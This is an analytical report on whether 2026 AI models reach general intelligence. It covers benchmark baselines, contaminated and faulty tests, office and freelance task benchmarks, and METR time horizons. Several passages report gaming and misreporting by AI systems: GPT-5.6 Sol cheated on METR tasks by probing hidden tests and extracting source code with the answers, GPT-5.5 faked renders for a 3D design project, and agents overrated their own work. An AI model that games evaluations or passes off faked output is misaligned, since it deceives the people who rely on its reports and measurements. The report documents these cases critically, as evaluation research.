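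OpenAI's table has no column for human scores. The one human score above comes from an anonymous web page, insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), which gives 69.7% for experts with PhD-level knowledge. The benchmark consists of 198 questions that two expert annotators both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection should favour experts, since it removes questions on which they disagree. Astra still answered about 190 correctly, compared with about 138 for the experts. Astra would score higher even if the expert baseline were 20 points too low.

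Newer models have passed some of these scores. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 51.4% on AutomationBench, according to Anthropic's figures in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). It scored 89.3% for computer use on OSWorld 2.1, but that is a later version of the test, so the score doesn't show how far the model is ahead of Astra.

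OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Only Fable 5.2 scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis is an independent testing firm, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's own measurements.

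### A percentage of tasks is not a percentile

A model's percentile among people depends on how people do on the same tasks. Scores of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench therefore don't show that the model is slightly better than the average person on the first and slightly worse on the second.

Suppose office workers average 90% on one test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 30% on a harder test, with a standard deviation of 15. If their scores follow a bell curve, a system that gets 80% on the easier test outperforms only about 2% of the workers, while one that gets 60% on the harder test outperforms about 98%. So Astra's lowest score in the table could conceivably be higher than most office workers would get, but only a human baseline could show whether it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, a physicist who has to answer questions on ancient languages would probably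 score far below 57%.

Partial credit also means that Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld could describe results that an employer would regard as very different. Astra may have finished nearly three quarters of the tasks and got nowhere with the rest, or it may have got nearly three quarters of the way through every task and finished none.

The choice of tests can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. On version 5, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The models' settings may have differed slightly, but the gap between them shifted by more than 12 points mostly because the index changed. The drop from 61.2 to 57 does not show that Astra got worse, and neither number is a percentage of human ability.

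### Faulty and leaked questions

Even a score with a good human baseline can be misleading if the questions are faulty or the system has seen them before. SWE-bench Verified, long the most closely watched coding benchmark, turned out to have both problems. It consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model proposes a fix for each bug, and automated tests check whether it works.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a detail that the problem description never mentions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

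The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, since the auditors looked at problems that models often failed. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that wrote a correct repair every time but never matched what the faulty tests expected would score at most 83.6%. A model that remembered the original repairs from its training could score higher. Faulty tests lower scores and memorization raises them, so the two effects can partly cancel out, and a plausible score doesn't show that the benchmark is sound.

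OpenAI built a newer version of one of Astra's cybersecurity tests because it was worried that the model might have already seen the older material. Astra scored 100% on the original test, ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the newer version, which uses 20 flaws from June to August 2026, it scored 39%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 11.5% at settings close to Astra's.

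The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires, so these drops don't prove that the models had memorised the older ones. Even so, Astra's 100% on the older test doesn't mean that it can exploit every flaw, and the same caution applies to the other near-perfect scores. Leaked questions are less of a worry for AutomationBench, where even the best models fail about half the time.

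### Feats of different systems

A list of impressive results can also mislead if the results come from different models. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI attributed the proof to a more capable internal model than Astra. Readers could easily credit Astra with the proof, because the disclosure came within days of claims that Astra was AGI. Astra put the proof in a form that a computer could check, and verified it. Independent mathematicians had not yet confirmed the result when the Society wrote.

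OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the best known bound from 246 to 240. This result is better evidence about Astra than the Navier–Stokes proof, although "helped" leaves open how much people contributed.

The same rule applies to models from different companies. If someone combined Astra's mathematics score, Fable 5.2's expert-knowledge score and the office score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which reached 53.9% on AutomationBench, they would have an impressive profile of a system that doesn't exist. The OECD's ratings have the same problem.

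The AGI Society, which holds an annual AGI research conference, wrote its comparison after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. It set Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. More practical tests include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, which checks whether it could do the jobs that people are paid for.

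The Society concluded that evidence favours Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but no one has directly evaluated it on others. It also found no generally accepted test for AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society's table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. This is easier to justify than crediting Astra with another model's proof, since a new model can usually do most of what its predecessor could. But a new model can do worse on some tasks, as Fable 5.1 does in OpenAI's table. It scores slightly lower than Fable 5 on two coding benchmarks, and 58.1% compared with 60.9% on a set of health questions. Testers would need to repeat the older experiments with Astra to be sure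 it gets the same results.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

One of the proposals that the Society considered has a pass mark. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, the critic whose five trials appeared earlier, made a bet in December 2024. Four of the five trials are on the new list, without the one about cooking, because the two men wanted to leave robotics out. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they ask whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these ten things by that date:

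1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without made-up facts
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
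5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

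If AI manages eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000. Both agree that eight would be strong evidence of generality. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at reasonable cost. A panel of judges will decide whether each task was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

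After Astra's launch, Marcus said it met only one or two of the ten, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). *2025 in AI predictions* records his 2025 prediction that no single system would solve more than four by the end of that year. His count for Astra is the opinion of one party to the bet, which remains open until the end of 2027.

The most likely candidates seem to be the tasks about games and proofs. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than most of the people who completed them, but "almost any new video game" covers much more than small puzzles on a grid. According to OpenAI, Astra also converted the Navier–Stokes proof. But an amendment to the bet requires a system to convert 20 out of 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics, and one success is little evidence that Astra could do that. The launch scores are almost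 no help in judging the tasks about the film, the novel and the obituaries. Astra has neither met nor failed the tasks it hasn't been tested on, so one or two is better read as the number that Marcus accepts so far than as the most Astra could do.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The scoring supports this, because only seven tasks remain without the book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery, so a system must do at least one of those three to reach eight. Brundage would still lose the bet if a system matched a well-educated adult at everything, and a competent lawyer, programmer and mathematician as well. Fortune (2026) presents the list as a concrete version of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, but the bet is older than their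 paper and much more demanding. Passing would be impressive evidence of generality, but a system could fail and still count as AGI under most definitions.

### Why scores rise together

Across many models, scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so if Astra does well in mathematics, science and coding, one might expect it to do well at most other things too. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and found that one common factor accounted for 66% of the variation in test scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people.

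Later work found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten popular benchmarks and 156 models, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

The usual model behind these figures is simple. If z is a system's score on a benchmark, measured in standard deviations from the average of all the systems, then

z = λg + e

where g is the system's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is whatever is specific to that system on that benchmark. With g also measured in standard deviations, the common factor explains a share λ² of the variation. A share of 75% implies a typical loading of about 0.87 and leaves e with a standard deviation of 0.5. So even with a strong common factor, a system will often land half a standard deviation above or below the score that its general ability predicts.

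A more important limitation is that the factor describes how systems differ from one another, not how they compare with people. If three models scored 60, 75 and 90% in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20% at sorting invoices, the correlation would be perfect and one factor would explain all the variation in their scores. But if people scored 50% in mathematics and 99% at sorting invoices, the best model would be far above them on the first task and far below them on the second. Correlations between models can't rule out such a jagged profile. A task that every model failed completely wouldn't affect the factor, because the scores wouldn't vary.

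The mix of models also affects how strongly scores correlate. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 18, nearly all abilities would correlate strongly, because older children are better at almost everything. Similarly, models with more weights tended to score higher on the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample. They also suggest that people's scores are noisier than models' because people get tired and lose concentration. They declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence" because they would expect true AGI to be evident on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

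Studies with fewer models find weaker links between some abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that all the correlations between six major benchmarks were positive, but the correlation between writing code and answering hard knowledge questions was only 0.04. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models, so that figure could easily be due to chance. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found separate factors for reasoning and for basic language modelling, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks.

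The common factor is therefore evidence that a model that beats its rivals on several benchmarks will also beat them on a similar one, but it is only weak evidence that the model will perform at human level on an untested task.

### Simple tasks that strong models fail

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes from its 75% result that if ten popular benchmarks mostly measure one thing, an eleventh of the same kind will add little. It recommends testing basic cognitive tasks instead. One such task is counting a row of identical symbols, which Claude Sonnet 5 failed in Dai and Fan's experiment once the row was long enough.

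OpenAI's own table includes another example, a test of copying printed string quartets into digital notation. A perfect copy scores 1, and the score falls with the number of corrections needed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19, although it answered 94.6% of the graduate-level science questions correctly. OpenAI doesn't report a score for musicians, but copying out a printed part is routine for anyone who reads music. The next model, Astra, scored 0.84, so a list of simple failures can go out of date within months.

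People also find it easy to admit ignorance, at least when they have nothing to gain by guessing. When Gemini 4 Carbon came out in November 2026, it led the Intelligence Index and had the best score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers. It scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, as the scale suggests, a model could get 54 by answering 70% of the questions correctly and 16% wrongly, and declining the rest. The 16% is worrying because the model could have said that it didn't know, whereas getting only 70% right may just mean that the questions are hard.

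The newest models still perform unevenly, even when tested only on professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested them on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it "bad" at software engineering, a field in which OpenAI had called the model's predecessor the best to date. Each field had only 19 tasks on average, so a slightly different set of tasks could change the ranking within a field.

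## Evidence from paid and professional work

Paid work is a demanding test of whether AI systems can combine abilities. An office worker given a vague request such as "can you sort out the Henderson contract?" has to work out what the client wants, find the right files, use several programs, notice their own mistakes and perhaps phone someone annoyed about the delay. Most benchmark questions require only one or two of these things. Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system on the whole workflow it will handle.

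In 2026, the best AI systems matched or beat experienced professionals in about three quarters of comparisons on well-specified office tasks, but they completed only about one in six freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. If its failures are independent and no one corrects them, it will finish the job correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With 20 steps, the figure is about 36%. To finish a ten-step job correctly 95% of the time, the system would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

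Correcting errors makes a big difference. Suppose the system gets a step right with probability p, notices a share d of its mistakes, and fixes a share f of the mistakes it notices. The reliability of each step is then

r = p + (1 − p) × d × f

If the system detects 80% of its mistakes and fixes 90% of those, the success rate per step, r, rises from 95% to 98.6%, and the chance of finishing the ten-step job rises from 60% to 87%. If it detects every mistake but can't fix any, the chance stays at 60%.

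The calculation shows that good scores on separate steps don't guarantee a good result, but it doesn't show how often a real system will succeed, because real failures tend to cluster. A system that misunderstands the client, for example, may get all ten steps wrong. If all the failures fell on the same 5% of jobs, the system would get every step right on the other 95%.

### GDPval: office tasks with clear instructions

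*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from work in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a price list and international standards that the system has to find online. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

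Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. They do this for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and spend over an hour on each comparison. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders also agree with one another only 71% of the time, so one grader's verdict is weak evidence of which work is better.

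When the benchmark launched in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

The 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each win 43% of the time, so each would score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above this, which means graders preferred its work to the expert's more often than the reverse. Opus 4.1 scored below 50%, so graders preferred the expert's work more often, since two equals would each score at least 50% however often they tied.

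This is strong evidence against the breadth reading of the claim, because a 74% average can hide only a limited number of weak occupations. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied every comparison in its best occupations, it would have needed to win or tie more than 57% of comparisons in at least 18 of the 44 to reach that average, assuming each occupation counts equally.

The tasks are easier than a job because the prompt supplies everything the worker would need to know about the assignment. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt left out some of this context. They also excluded tasks that require communicating with other people, using a company's own software or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. So a model that can write an excellent quote may still be unable to find out from a hesitant customer what to quote for.

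Newer models don't always do better on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, which gives models Elo ratings. GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's, which means Astra's work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's under the standard Elo formula. Astra may have rated lower because it did less work on each task, taking 24 turns per task to Sol's 45. The gap doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

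### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. One project was to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company to match a voiceover. Others involved designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or arranging a song. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200.

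The AI system gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. They count a project as automated if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were very basic, such as empty files, eight-second videos in place of eight-minute ones, and pictures of a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

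By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its initial score was 16.1% because evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI's leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

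Better models explain only part of the rise. The first systems had one hour and $30 worth of computation per project. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, $150, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to critique its work. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents rated their own work too highly. The critic opens the files and checks them as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. In the formula above, the critic raises d, the share of mistakes the system detects. It counts as part of the system, like any other built-in tool.

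The human score on this benchmark is 100% because the freelancer's own work sets the standard. No one has measured how often a second freelancer would match the first, but the rate is surely below 100%. The gap between Fable 5 and a typical freelancer is therefore smaller than the gap between 15.8% and 100%, but the failures above suggest that it is still large.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

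| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard for success | As good as an expert's work | As good as a freelancer's work and acceptable to a client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
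| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score in July 2026 | No comparable score | 15.8% |

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham attributed the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to the length of the projects and to AI systems' general weakness with images, sound and video. That weakness now looks like a much better explanation than project length. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the success rate didn't fall for longer projects and, if anything, rose slightly. Every model failed at certain short jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

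This pattern counts against a simple version of the compounding argument, in which longer jobs fail more often because they offer more chances for mistakes. Time-horizon estimates rely on a similar link between length and difficulty. A missing ability, such as checking whether an animation looks right, seems to matter more than the number of steps. The evidence isn't conclusive, because hours are only a rough guide to the number of dependent steps, and even Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, too few to reveal a modest trend.

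A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, supports the same conclusion. Its tasks in investment banking, consulting and law take professionals about two hours, far less than a typical GDPval task, yet the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. The relevant documents are mixed with files from unrelated projects, as on a real office computer. But the tasks were also revised to make them harder for AI, and a language model grades the answers against a list of facts, so the unrelated files may not be what lowers the scores.

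Scores also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its decisions on older models matched those of human graders. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that people accepted. In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to fake the pictures. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the same computer skills that AI workers lack. High scores from AI judges on professional work therefore need a human check.

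Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers a whole job, since both leave out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Their scores are consistent with a system that can do much of an office worker's writing and analysis but little of a video editor's work. They support the full-coverage reading of the claim, at least for the systems tested by July 2026, because Fable 5 fell short on most projects that freelancers had completed.

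### Research questions with no answer key

Research is a good test of judgement because no one knows in advance which approach will work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

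Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, graphics processors for experiments, and access to the open web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission. The two agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept").

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, nine out of 11 of whom had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also proposed initial hypotheses similar to the human authors'.

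Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring several methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

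The agents could also request reviews from other AI systems. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the experiments. So f was low for the mistakes that mattered, and even a high d would have done little good. We can't be sure that d was high, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate.

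Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were far from the borderline, and GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions in a different harness, produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues have published most of their materials so other experts can judge for themselves. They had not yet tested the stronger models released later in the year.

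The failures show that the agents fell short of expert researchers, who had worked on the questions for months. This is limited evidence against human-level ability, because most adults couldn't write a NeurIPS paper even with much longer than six days. The failures also show that a system can complete every technical step of a project and still not do the project well, which is the main reason to be cautious about adding up scores on separate skills.

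### What happened when a software company adopted AI

Field studies follow real work, but they usually measure what people and AI produce together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

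Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI. The share that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Because the developers chose when to adopt AI, none of these methods can establish the exact figure.

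The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes later reversed didn't rise. When developers adopted AI, output rose by 44% in newer parts of the code and by 12% in older parts, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84%. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company did not limit its developers' AI use, and the researchers advise treating the gains as an upper bound for the industry.

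More code doesn't necessarily mean more software, and He and colleagues didn't measure how much the added code accomplished. Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed to release a program, and the rest goes to design, testing and decisions that don't speed up. If coding becomes twice as fast, each release takes 2/3 + (1/3)/2 = 83% as long, so the number of releases rises by only 20%.

### What weak economic effects can show

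A capable AI system can have little economic effect for years, so if companies that use AI don't become much more productive or profitable, that doesn't show that it can't do much real work. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. Even if an AI system could do everything an accountant does, a firm would still have to connect the system to its records and decide who was liable for the system's mistakes. In some places the law would still require a person to sign the accounts. The system might also cost more than the accountant.

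These explanations are more convincing for a hospital than for someone hiring a freelancer to design a logo. That client could try an AI system the same afternoon without anyone's approval. Freelance markets should therefore respond to new AI abilities sooner than most of the economy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reported that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Clients were evidently still paying people, but changes in demand don't show which projects an AI system could have finished alone.

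Human help can also make AI look more capable than it is. In 2025, the company Intology reported that a major conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its research system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. They add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that succeed, in which case people have judged which work is good. The agents in their own study also had some help, including a longer deadline and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly.

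The doubled output at the software company is ambiguous in the same way. Developers still decided what to build and reviewed most of the changes, so we can't tell from the figure what the AI would have produced without them. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a tool that helps an engineer do twice as much work doesn't meet its definition, even if it makes a lot of money.

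## Measured trends and the case for an early transition

An AI system that fails most freelance projects today might complete them next year, so people who expect AGI soon often argue from the trend in AI capability rather than its present level. Their argument has four premises:

1. Measured capability has risen steadily for years.
2. The measures track general ability, not just skill at one kind of task.
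3. The trend will continue or speed up.
4. At that rate, the remaining gap will close within a few years.

In three and a half years, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems complete about half the time has grown from a few minutes of human work to about a week. But those tasks are well specified and easy to check, and AI agents do much worse on the everyday research work of an AI company.

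### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

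p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t = h. The parameter b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these figures give b = 1. The curve then predicts a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and 9% on a 160-hour task. The model would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

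The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, so a system's chance on any one task of that length may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and METR (2026) stressed that it isn't the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

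A long task in METR's sense resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

### From four minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The first four rows come from estimates METR (2026) published in January, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

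| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to chart) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

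The estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. METR later fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

The rate of growth depends on where one starts counting.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
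| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The measured trend also depends on the tasks. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR can find the length at which a system succeeds half the time only if the system fails enough tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other lengths are estimates. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why its interval extends to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as insisting the result is very noisy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described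 the suite as nearly saturated.

The 2025 results had a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models then were. The topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited its submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

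METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest tasks appear to be estimates, so "a week" is approximate. But even a twofold error would amount to only one doubling, and the horizon has doubled more than nine times since GPT-4.

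### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The models do not all have to take the same tests. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one. Epoch AI can use B's two results to estimate how much harder the second test is, and then compare A with C. The index can therefore keep tracking progress after the best models reach 100% on an old benchmark.

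The highest score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, it has risen almost linearly, by about 14 points a year. (An earlier Epoch analysis put the rate at about 15.) If this trend continues, the best model at the start of 2027 will score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figures. This agreement is partly to be expected, because the rule comes from comparing the same models on both measures, but it does suggest that METR's trend isn't peculiar to one set of software tasks.

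The index includes no human score, so no one can tell from it what score an AGI would need. It also has the same gaps as its benchmarks. If none of them tests whether a system remembers last week's instructions, a model can gain 14 points without getting any better at remembering them.

### How the trend compares with real research work

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tested whether its trend extends beyond software to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, often using less robust data. It found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

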